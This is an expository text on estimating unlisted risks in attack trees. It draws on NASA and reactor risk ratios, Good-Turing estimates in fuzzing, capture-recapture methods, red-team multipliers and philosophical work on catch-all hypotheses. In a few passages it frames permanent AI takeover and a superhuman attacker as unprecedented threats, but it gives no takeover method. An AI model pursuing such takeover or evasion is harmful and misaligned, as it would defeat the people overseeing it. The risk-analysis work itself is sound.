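*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) provides evidence about real values by comparing total risk with known risk for systems with long histories.

Their Shuttle data come from Hamlin (2011), *Shuttle Risk Progression*. Hamlin applied NASA's risk model from late in the program, which included the lessons of 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier milestones. This gave a retrospective estimate of about 1 in 12 for the chance of losing the crew on the first flight. A 1982 estimate based on engineering judgment was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

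Benjamin then recalculated the early risks as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had never happened. He replaced the hindsight probabilities for the two causes, a solid rocket motor failure and a debris strike during ascent, with the much lower values NASA assigned late in the program. The result approximates what a detailed risk model would have shown at the time. The hindsight risk was about 5 times this known risk before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about 3 times before the 87th.

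Most older rockets never had a risk model, so Benjamin and colleagues worked from launch records. Soyuz and its close relative Molniya failed very often at first, then improved slowly over a long period. The curve fitted to the early failures starts at a failure probability of 0.72. This is about 10 times the starting value of the later period's curve, which is 0.073 when extended back to the first flight and which they treat as the known risk.

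| System | Total risk divided by known risk | Implied completeness factor |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya, first flights | about 10 | 0.1 |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | about 5 | 0.2 |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 87 | about 3 | 0.33 |
| Atlas, first flights | about 3 | 0.33 |
| Delta, first flights | about 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear core melt, against a 1975 study | 4 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.25 |

Delta did well because its designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, so most of the surprises had already occurred before Delta flew. The Soviet Union built Soyuz in a great hurry, which Benjamin and colleagues think explains its high ratio.

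They turn these results into guidelines for new systems. A project with little time pressure and familiar technology should assume that unknown risk is about equal to known risk, which corresponds to a completeness factor of 0.5. If the technology is new, the schedule is tight and cost matters at least as much as safety, the project should assume that unknown risk is about 4 times known risk (a factor of 0.2), or up to 9 times in extreme cases (a factor of 0.1).

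These numbers measure the missing risk less directly than they appear to. Nobody listed the causes of failure for the early Soyuz, so its "known" risk is only what remained after engineers had fixed the early problems. A falling failure rate can also reflect better manufacturing or more practiced crews. In the longer journal version, Benjamin and colleagues report that across 19 launch systems, 28% of the first few launches failed, against about 7% of all launches, a factor of 4 that includes improvements of every kind.

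The Shuttle ratio has a different problem, which is that both accidents came from causes engineers knew about but underrated, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. NASA knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings in the rocket motors could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. In an attack tree, these causes would be leaves with probabilities that are too low, not missing branches. The factor of 5 therefore covers both kinds of error. An analyst who has already raised her leaf probabilities to allow for optimism would count the same error twice if she then used the factor for missing branches alone.

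### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power provides a cleaner comparison, because decades of operation followed the estimate. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first detailed, full-scope risk model of a nuclear plant, estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2014 there had been three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is 1 in 5,000, or 4 times the study's figure. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate 10 times the study's figure. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the estimate.

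They also sort the accidents by cause. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study hadn't considered as a cause. Chernobyl began with operator actions that no risk model of the time covered. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what the study predicted. On this reading, the study was about right on the causes it included, and nearly all of the gap came from causes it left out. This is the best evidence here that missing branches can outweigh listed ones, though it rests on three accidents, and two of them happened outside the United States, while the study was about US plants.

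The ratio also depends on how people count accidents and reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core damage events, because Fukushima can count as one accident or as three damaged reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists published estimates from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, which is 2 to 40 times the study's figure. The estimates vary with which accidents and reactors they include. The factor of 10 comes from a period that ends just after an accident, which makes the rate look higher.

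When there was less operating experience to go on, some reviewers concluded that the study was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends the conclusions of a US industry research institute, judged the average core-melt figure most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than 4 times too low. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the prediction with operating experience five years before Chernobyl and concluded that it "cannot be an underestimation". Harold Lewis, who chaired the official review, was more careful. He said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his committee had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

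Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner, objects to the comparison because accident statistics treat all reactors, past and present, as interchangeable. He gives the example of US presidents, four of whom were assassinated in 211 years. That is a yearly risk of 0.019, or 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying on the job. Few people would use that figure for a modern president, who has far better protection than Lincoln did.

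The US has had one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years, which Apostolakis converts to an average estimate of about 1 in 3,800 per year. Recent risk models of US plants average about 1 in 21,000. The gap would imply a completeness factor of about 0.2 if plants had stayed the same, but the accident was Three Mile Island in 1979, and regulators and operators have since changed the equipment, the training and the rules. Some of the gap therefore reflects progress, though we can't tell from the record how much. Apostolakis's objection is a strong argument against applying the old ratio to today's plants, but it doesn't defend the 1975 estimate, which was about plants as they were before those changes.

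### How unknown risk falls

If engineers learn from each accident, the ratio should fall with experience. Benjamin and colleagues found that early in a launch program, while unknown risks still outweighed known ones, the chance of losing the vehicle typically halved about every 40 flights, with similar rates for all the rockets they examined. Their guidelines drop the allowance for unknown risk entirely after 125 flights if the failure rate has leveled off.

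They attribute the similar rates to a common policy of tracking down and removing each unknown or underrated cause when it appeared. Many of the fixes also protected against causes that nobody had identified. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, which would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps rather than along a smooth curve, and that it barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had addressed the main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, to comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, and the extra debris raised the total risk by about 80%. The large reductions came after disasters, while successful flights did little by themselves to remove the unknown risk.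 Benjamin and colleagues think that earlier successes made NASA overconfident.

### What changes with an attacker

All of these ratios come from accidents, but an attacker searches for the gaps in a risk model. The accident record can't be used to estimate how much that search adds to the risk. The NRC notes that published uncertainty ranges for core damage typically leave out security-related scenarios.

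Independence is also harder to justify, because the same skill helps an attacker with listed and unlisted routes, and closing the listed ones gives the attacker a reason to look for others. Assuming independence does little harm when P_T is known, as the range from 0.20 to 0.30 showed. The greater danger is in predicting how a defender's change will affect P_T.

Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio because broad protections tend to reduce known and unknown risk together. They warn that this fails when a fix targets one scenario, and many security fixes do. The three routes in the earlier tree have probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If the total risk is 5 times the known risk, it is about 0.48. If the defender then blocks the 0.05 route and the analyst keeps the same ratio, her estimate falls to about 0.25, although the defender has done nothing about the missing routes.

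Fixing the flaws that surprises reveal still works against attackers, but less reliably. A rocket explosion is hard to overlook, but an intruder may leave no trace and use the same route again. Once the defender closes that route, the intruder can look for another, so the unknown risk may not halve at regular intervals.

A defender of the method can answer much of this with a record of attacks. A bank could compare the routes intruders used over the past ten years with those in its attack tree at the time. Those intruders were already searching for gaps, so the ratio reflects their searching and the method needs no assumption about nature. I think this is the right way to apply the method to ordinary crime, at least for intrusions that the bank detects.

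 It stops working when the new attacker searches much better than anyone in the record.

### What changes when the event happens only once

Rocket engineers could learn from failures because they could launch again. For an event that can happen only once, such as a permanent takeover by an AI, the surprise that reveals a missing branch may also be one that nobody can recover from. The halving every 40 flights then doesn't apply, and the analyst has to use the ratio for a first flight, which is usually the highest.

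Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much depends on repetition. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but concede that if they are wrong it could fail once in a thousand. The upper limit on the chance of failure at the next use is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the safety argument is mistaken. Accident-free use lowers the limit slowly. An analyst who starts with 80% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident to justify a limit of 1 in 10,000, and has none of this evidence before the first use.

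She may also have no basis for estimating P_T. Everett and Dezfuli don't see this as a serious constraint, because they think someone with no belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This goes too far, because an analyst who has no idea how likely the event is can still have good reason to think her tree is incomplete, given how many other trees were.

A defender of the method could also reply that the completeness factor describes how well people list the causes of failure in complicated new systems, and that there is a record of this even when the system itself has no precedent. The analyst could borrow a factor from projects with similar time pressure and similarly new technology, and calculate the total as P_K / C. With P_K at 0.05 and a factor of 0.2, the total would be 0.25. Near misses could help her adjust the factor before any disaster. Bishop and colleagues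 call for research into how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly.

With the borrowed factor, however, an analyst who finds less also allows less for what she missed. If the factor is 0.2, an analyst who found only one route, worth 0.001, would get a total of 0.005, while a colleague who found routes worth 0.1 in the same system would get 0.5. The factor also can't be 0.2 for a tree that already gives 0.3, because the total would be 1.5. A belief about P_T would correct both errors, but the record can't supply one for an unprecedented event.

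## Estimating the missing part from the rate of new discoveries

The methods in the last section require a history of failures, which an unprecedented event doesn't have. But an analyst does have a record of her own search. If every few attempts still turn up something new, her list is probably missing a lot, whereas weeks of finding only repeats mean that a search like hers has less left to find. Ecologists and software testers use a formula that converts such a record into a probability.

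### Counting what turns up only once

Suppose an ecologist traps 10,000 insects in a forest and sorts them by species, and 50 of the species turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next insect belongs to a new species is

number of species caught once / number of insects caught = 50 / 10,000 = 0.005.

Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, the probability that the next trial of a search turns up something not seen before. The formula works by treating each insect in turn as if she had caught it last. Its species is missing from the other 9,999 only if she caught that species once. This is true of 50 of her 10,000 insects, so the estimated rate of new discoveries is 0.005. She can calculate it without knowing how many species there are or how common they are. If each of n trials yields species i with probability pᵢ, the expected value of the estimate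 is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ and the expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The two differ by a single trial, which hardly matters when n is large.

The result is the probability that the next insect belongs to a new species. It doesn't tell us how many species remain uncaught, because thousands could share the 0.005 if each were rare enough. The chance of finding at least one new species among the next 100 insects is much higher, at 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.39. This matters because an attacker who needs just one new route may be able to make many attempts.

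The formula needs data from many people searching separately. One analyst's attack tree isn't enough, because she lists each route only once. Every route is then a singleton (an item that turned up once), and the formula gives 1 however complete the tree is. Suppose instead that 40 security engineers each name the first way they would try to enter a building, and 8 of the routes are named by only one engineer each. The chance that a 41st engineer names a new route is then about 8/40, or 0.2. This differs from the residual probability P_U because a new route may not work.

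### From insects to software

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", treats each input as an insect whose species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it crashes the program. A fuzzer can run a million inputs in a few minutes, while one rainforest survey took 102 researchers 66 person-years to collect 129,494 insects and other arthropods.

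Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes, and 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. Because the first crash would count as a new species, the chance of a crash on the next input can't exceed the chance of a new species. This gives the tester an upper bound on the remaining risk even though she has never seen a failure. Without the estimate, she could only look at the time since the last new path, which often jumped by several orders of magnitude within a minute.

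To test the method, Böhme ran ten 100-hour fuzzing campaigns on each of six programs. The ten risk estimates for any one program stayed within a single order of magnitude, while estimates for different programs were up to three orders apart. A related formula estimates the total number of paths the fuzzer could ever find, using the paths that came up once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

total ≈ paths found + f₁² / (2f₂).

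For the image library after 12 hours, this gives 4,944 + 447² / 140, or about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. In the six-program test, the estimated totals came within 10% of their final values after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. Those final values were themselves estimates, made at 100 hours, so the test shows that the estimates stabilize but can't show whether they are accurate.

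They can also settle too early. The image library run seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 paths just before the six-hour mark, but then the fuzzer suddenly found many more. One cause of such jumps is a "magic number", a code that must appear at the start of certain files before a program will process the rest. Until the fuzzer finds the right code, the paths behind it don't appear in its data, even as singletons. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that never visits Madagascar.

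Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, later tested the estimates by running the fuzzer for as many inputs again and counting how many reached new code. When the fuzzer used a fixed strategy, the Good-Turing estimate was usually too high, and on seven of eight programs the average error was larger than the true value. The main reason is that one input can reach hundreds of pieces of code for the first time, and each counts as a singleton. In their illustration, the hundredth input raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021, which gives an impossible "probability" of 10.21. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. The illustration has three, so the estimate is 0.03. In the experiments, this change cut the typical error to about a fifth.

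The same correction makes sense for attack trees. If a team breaks into a server and lists thirty things it could do from there, it has made only one discovery.

On four programs with real bugs, even the improved estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding a new one. The estimate held as an upper bound, and overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a tester who took it as the actual risk would be far too pessimistic.

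### When the search learns as it goes

Many popular fuzzers adapt as they run. They save any input that reaches new code and generate further inputs from it, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the campaign. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that this chance stays constant. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer is adaptive. A tester who stops when the estimated risk falls to her target might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls that low.

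This bias may fade in the long run, as Böhme argued in 2018, because the fuzzer changes its strategy only when it discovers something, and discoveries become rarer. But a day isn't long enough for that. In 24-hour campaigns, Lee and Böhme tried two corrections from the 2021 work. One counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved an input, and its estimates were too low by a factor of more than 100 on all eight programs. The other makes a separate estimate for each saved input and combines them. Its estimates were too high, typically by a factor of about 70, or about 30 with Lee and Böhme's own improvement added.

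Human attackers adapt too. A red team that gets past one badly installed lock will look for others by the same installer. If it then stops making new discoveries, the standard estimate could be too low, which is more dangerous for a defender than an estimate that is too high.

### What the overlap between two teams can show

Capture-recapture is another method from ecology, and it estimates how many items exist in total. Suppose two teams search the same system independently. Team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are on both lists. Team B found half of what team A found, so it presumably finds about half of everything, and its 15 flaws are half of the total:

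total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, which leaves about 5.

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) compares this to catching fish in a lake twice and counting how many appear in both catches, and argues that the method doesn't work for software flaws found by fuzzing. A fish caught twice is clearly the same fish, but it often isn't clear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Testers may call them one flaw if one fix removes both, but then they have to decide whether changes to several lines of code are one fix or two. In the example, if the teams describe 4 of the 10 shared flaws so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 6 and the estimated total rises to 50. With no change to the system, the estimated number left to find rises from 5 to 21.

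Spring also objects that the two searches aren't statistically independent. Suppose each team has a 0.9 probability of finding each of a system's 20 easy flaws and a 0.1 probability of finding each of its 80 hard ones. On average, each team finds 26 flaws, and 17 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 40. The teams have found 35 between them, so they would conclude that about 5 are left when there are actually 65. The large overlap comes almost entirely from the easy flaws. Two teams with similar training would have the same problem with an attack tree, since each would confirm the other's list of obvious routes.

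Spring claims more broadly that undiscovered vulnerabilities are, for practical purposes, unlimited. Spring reasons that a method for identifying every vulnerable state of every program would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Computing theory has shown that no general method can do this, so no method can identify every vulnerable state either. Real computers are finite, but a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory has too many possible states to check, a number more than 8 billion digits long. The number of vulnerabilities also depends on what the owner wants to allow, since answering queries from anyone on the internet is normal for some servers and a vulnerability in others.

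This is a good reason to distrust any claim that exactly five flaws remain. The halting problem rules out a general method for listing all flaws, but that doesn't show that any particular program has an unlimited number. It is a weaker reason to reject the Good-Turing estimate, which doesn't require a finite total. An endless supply of flaws can still have a small combined probability if most of them are extremely hard to find, though how hard they are to find depends on who is searching.

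### Which attacker the estimate covers

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a security company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop. Böhme proposes that they use the Good-Turing estimate. According to the paper, it gives the probability that an attacker "with similar or less resources and a fuzzer with ..." finds a flaw the tester missed.

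Resources matter because the estimate is for a single trial, and an attacker with more computers can run more trials. Efficiency matters because the estimate depends on how the tester searches. Böhme gives the example of a flaw in a phone app that shows up only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never trigger the flaw, however long it runs, so its estimate won't include it. The tester also can't simply measure how much lies outside her search. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage* that it is impossible in general to decide whether a piece of code can be reached at all.

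Suppose a system has 50 ordinary flaws and 50 odd ones, and every trial turns up one flaw. A tester almost always finds ordinary flaws, because her chance of hitting any given odd flaw is only 2 in a million per trial, or 0.0001 for all 50 together. After 10,000 trials, she has found each ordinary flaw about 200 times and, on average, one odd flaw once. That one flaw seen once gives an estimated missing mass of 1/10,000, or 0.0001, which is almost exactly right for her way of searching.

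An attacker searches the same system differently and hits an odd flaw on 60% of trials, with each of the 50 odd flaws equally likely. The tester has missed 49 of them, so the chance that the attacker's first trial finds a flaw she has not seen is 0.6 × 49/50, or about 0.59. That is roughly 6,000 times her estimate. Her data would look the same if the attacker hit odd flaws on 1% of trials or on none, so no one can calculate the attacker's chance from her data alone.

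The estimate can still be useful if the analyst can bound how much the two searches differ. If the attacker is at most k times as likely as the tester to hit any given flaw on one trial, the attacker's missing mass is at most k times the tester's. If the tester's missing mass is 0.0001 and k is 10, the attacker's is at most 0.001. In the example k is 6,000, and an analyst who knows nothing about how the attacker searches can't bound k at all.

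Real tools differ in this way too. *FunFuzz* (2026) compares several fuzzers on GCC, a widely used compiler, running each for 24 hours. The count of failures found by one fuzzer, Fuzz4All, leveled off early, and its user might have concluded that few remained. The FunFuzz tool, which uses a language model to generate inputs, was still finding new failures when its 24 hours ended, and many of them never appeared in the other fuzzers' runs. Fuzz4All found relatively few failures that the others missed.

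*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) used software with 112 known bugs, so the researchers could count what each tool missed. The fuzzer AFL++ found 37, and CodeQL, which analyzes code without running it, found 31, so at least 44 bugs escaped both. In three of the programs, the fuzzers reached the code that contained many of the bugs but never created the conditions that trigger them. A tester who counted only newly reached code as a discovery could see the discovery rate approach zero while those bugs remained.

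### What teams of different strength could measure

A defender can meet Böhme's condition for the strongest current attackers by using the same search tools and spending as much on them. Her estimate then applies to those attackers, subject to the problems with adaptive searches. However, this approach requires her search to be as good as the attacker's.

For stronger attackers, she could try to measure how the missing part grows with skill. Suppose three red teams of increasing strength attack copies of the same network without sharing notes. The weakest team continues until its own estimate of the missing mass falls to 0.02. The organizers find that 10% of the middle team's successful attempts use a route missing from the weakest team's list, as do 30% of the strongest team's. For this network, she would have to multiply the weakest team's estimate by 5 to cover the middle team and by 15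 to cover the strongest.

The multipliers would give an analyst some basis for predicting the result for a slightly stronger team if they were similar across many systems and rose steadily with skill, but not if they varied wildly from one network to the next. The organizers should also check how many of the weaker teams' routes the strongest team finds. If it finds nearly all of them, it makes sense to place the teams on a single scale of strength. But when each team finds many routes that the others miss, the teams differ in kind, and a ranking by skill won't predict what the next attacker will find.

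The organizers could plant some flaws themselves, so that they know exactly which of them each team missed. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) similarly proposes testing the estimators used for software on artificial programs where the right answer is known. Planted flaws would show how well the statistics work, but they would include only the kinds of flaw the organizers can think of.

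Such an experiment can measure attackers only up to the strongest team that takes part. AI systems that attack better than people could extend the range, and evaluators have begun to test them. But an analyst worried about an attacker much stronger than any available team has no trials showing how that attacker would search. She can extrapolate from the multipliers she has, but how far to trust the extrapolation is a matter of judgment.

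## Setting the residual by judgment, or declining to set it

There are no records of attacks by a superintelligence, and nobody can run trials with one. An analyst can therefore either set the residual probability, P_U, by judgment or leave it blank. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about the same choice in science and business.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The scientists may have relied on a false theory, left something out of their model or made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

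P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe also has a chance of one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is a thousand times the report's figure. As in the similar calculation by Bishop and colleagues, nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

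A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably too low for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on them.

Some of their historical examples amount to missing branches. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They understood the theory, so a good reviewer might have caught the omission. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years without allowing for the heat from radioactive decay, which no reviewer could have added because nobody had discovered it yet.

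Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower, but they point out that when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also say that a small chance of error hardly matters for a moderate estimate, which might rise from 10% to 10.001%.

Attack trees usually give moderate estimates, like the 0.097 in the three-route example, but their chance of error isn't small. If A means that the tree lists every route, the analyst should be nearly certain that A is false. The first term is then nearly zero, so P(X) is close to P(X | not A). The formula doesn't help her estimate P(X | not A), the probability of a successful attack given that the tree is incomplete.

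### What the formula leaves open

In the original example too, the total depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total would be about 2 in a billion if that chance were one in a million, but 1 in 2,000 if it were 50%.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some critics feared could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis by the physicists Giddings and Mangano found no significant risk. It gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so we can learn almost nothing about the total risk from a number this small.

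For RHIC, an earlier collider in New York, one influential analysis put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety when people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this only in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A bad argument for safety can have a true conclusion, which is a reason not to assume that P(X | not A) is large.

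For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculate how low P(X | not A) would have to be, rather than estimating it. With 6.5 billion people at risk, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 requires a chance of disaster below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues say that we have "very little idea" of its value, and that nobody should assume a figure this low without a substantive argument. They grant that further independent arguments could reduce the chance of a flaw, and the numbers are only illustrative.

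An analyst can turn the question around in the same way for an attack tree. If the owner will tolerate a total risk of 0.2 and the listed routes give 0.097, P_U must be below about 0.114. She then needs only an upper limit on P_U, though she still has to justify it.

### Ord's figure for unforeseen risks

Toby Ord later gave an unlisted category a number himself. His book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that various risks will permanently destroy humanity's potential in the next 100 years. Ord gives unaligned AI about 1 in 10, "unforeseen" human-caused risks about 1 in 30, "other" human-caused risks about 1 in 50, and nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, reviews these figures.

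Of Ord's categories, only "unforeseen" is a residual branch. His "other" category is a group of named risks, including nanotechnology, dystopian societies and microbes brought back from other planets.

MichaelA is surprised that both categories come out so far above nuclear war, but has no better figures, and criticizes the precision more sharply. Ord says that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3, which for unforeseen risks means a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. MichaelA replies, "Only a factor of 3?!", and suggests that uncertainty of orders of magnitude may be appropriate even after years of research. Asteroid estimates can draw on observations and well-tested models, but nobody has either for unforeseen risks. A commenter adds that there are too few such events to test the estimates.

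Ord's list is also fairly complete by his own figures. If we put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and treat the risks as independent, the named risks come to about 0.15, and the unforeseen ones raise the total to about 0.18. The named risks then account for about 84% of the total, a higher completeness factor than for any early rocket or reactor in the engineering record except Delta. But Ord judged the AI risk as a whole, so his 1 in 10 should already allow for takeover routes that nobody has listed. The "unforeseen" figure is for dangers from other sources, so an analyst shouldn't use it as P_U for a tree of AI takeover.

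### The catch-all hypothesis

Some philosophers doubt that a residual branch can have a meaningful probability. They call the claim that something unlisted is true the catch-all hypothesis, a term from Abner Shimony's 1970 work. In a 1962 exchange on the same question, reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), the statistician George Barnard argued that once we allow for a hypothesis nobody has thought of, we can no longer make the probabilities add up properly. He preferred to compare how well the listed hypotheses fit the data. Leonard Savage replied that we can always complete the list by "tacking on a catch-all 'something else'".

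The label is easy to add but harder to use with evidence, because Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, meaning the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector testing a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The likelihoods are 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a dirty one. If she started with equal probabilities for the two, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is dirty.

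Then she realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Suppose she had reserved 1% for "something else" at the start. If "something else" covered only contaminated strips, its likelihood would be 1 and its probability would now be about 98%. If it made five positive tests only as likely as a dirty kitchen does, its probability would be about 2%. She couldn't have known which figure to use before she thought of the strips.

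The evidence still favors a dirty kitchen over a clean one by more than three million to one, however much probability the inspector reserves for the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore follow Shimony in giving the catch-all no definite number. The inspector can carry its probability through the calculation as an unknown, or make only statements conditional on the listed hypotheses. If the analyst does this with the three-route tree, she can still say that the 0.05 route is 2.5 times as likely to succeed as the 0.02 route. But she can't say how likely an attack is to succeed, which is often the reason for building a tree.

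The history of science suggests that the catch-all deserves substantial weight in scientific reasoning. According to a review by Votsis, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that were about as well supported as the theories of their day. This threatens any argument that rejects the known options one by one and accepts the last. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes such reasoning as unwarranted when we have reason to expect plausible options outside the list. A defender reasons in much the same way if she concludes that a system is safe because she has blocked every route in her tree. Stanford accepts that such reasoning usually works in everyday life, where people can think of most of the relevant options. That exception covers a tree built for burglars, but it doesn't extend to a superhuman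 attacker, because the defender can't be expected to think of most of the attacker's options.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the idea that we can't assign the catch-all a probability. Critics reason that we don't know what the catch-all contains, so we can't know how it relates to the evidence. De Canson replies that we can know a lot about a possibility without knowing its content. Suppose a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds you can think of are novels and poetry. You have good reason to think it is probably something else. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed can likewise expect that today's will fail too. De Canson adds that listed hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, and sometimes harder.

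This convincingly answers the claim that no evidence could ever bear on the catch-all. For an unprecedented attacker, though, the evidence is more like the friend's taste in books than the physicist's record of failed theories. The analyst may know that the attacker searches widely and prefers unguarded routes. That gives her a reason to raise P_U, but she can't determine from it whether the value should be 0.2 or 0.8.

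### What a new discovery changes

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when someone discovers a possibility she had never considered, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. Suppose an analyst is sure that an intruder will use either the door, with a probability of 0.6, or the window, with 0.4. Then she learns of a roof hatch. If she gives the hatch 0.1, the door and window fall to 0.54 and 0.36. If she gives it 0.5, they fall to 0.30 and 0.20. The rule allows either value for the hatch, because the door remains 1.5 times as likely as the window.

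Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model is "silent about the absolute levels" of the new probabilities. They defend it by noting that ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't supply a starting probability either. The defense is fair, but the analyst still needs a starting probability. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that the rule can determine all the new probabilities if the outcomes of different actions are independent. However, they assume that whoever makes the discovery also learns how likely the new possibility is, and an analyst setting P_U in advance hasn't made a discovery.

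Several philosophers reject the rule, and it isn't obviously right for attack trees. If the hatch turns out to be unlocked because the owner is careless, the window is probably unlocked too, so the probability of entry through the window should rise relative to entry through a heavy door.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, extend the theory to people who expect surprises. They add an outcome called "none of the above" and infer its probability from people's choices. Someone who is indifferent between winning a prize only if something unlisted happens and having a 10% chance of the same prize has a residual probability of 0.1. A patient might choose an old drug over a new one that she thinks is more likely to work, because she fears undiscovered side effects.

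In this version a discovery can shrink or enlarge the residual, "other". Finding a new route into a system leaves one fewer unknown, but just as the discovery of atoms showed scientists that they knew less than they had thought, the new route can reveal a whole class of attacks that the analyst had overlooked.

The method measures what a person believes, and a bet on a takeover would be hard to settle afterward. Even if the method worked perfectly, it wouldn't show that her residual of 0.1 was sensible.

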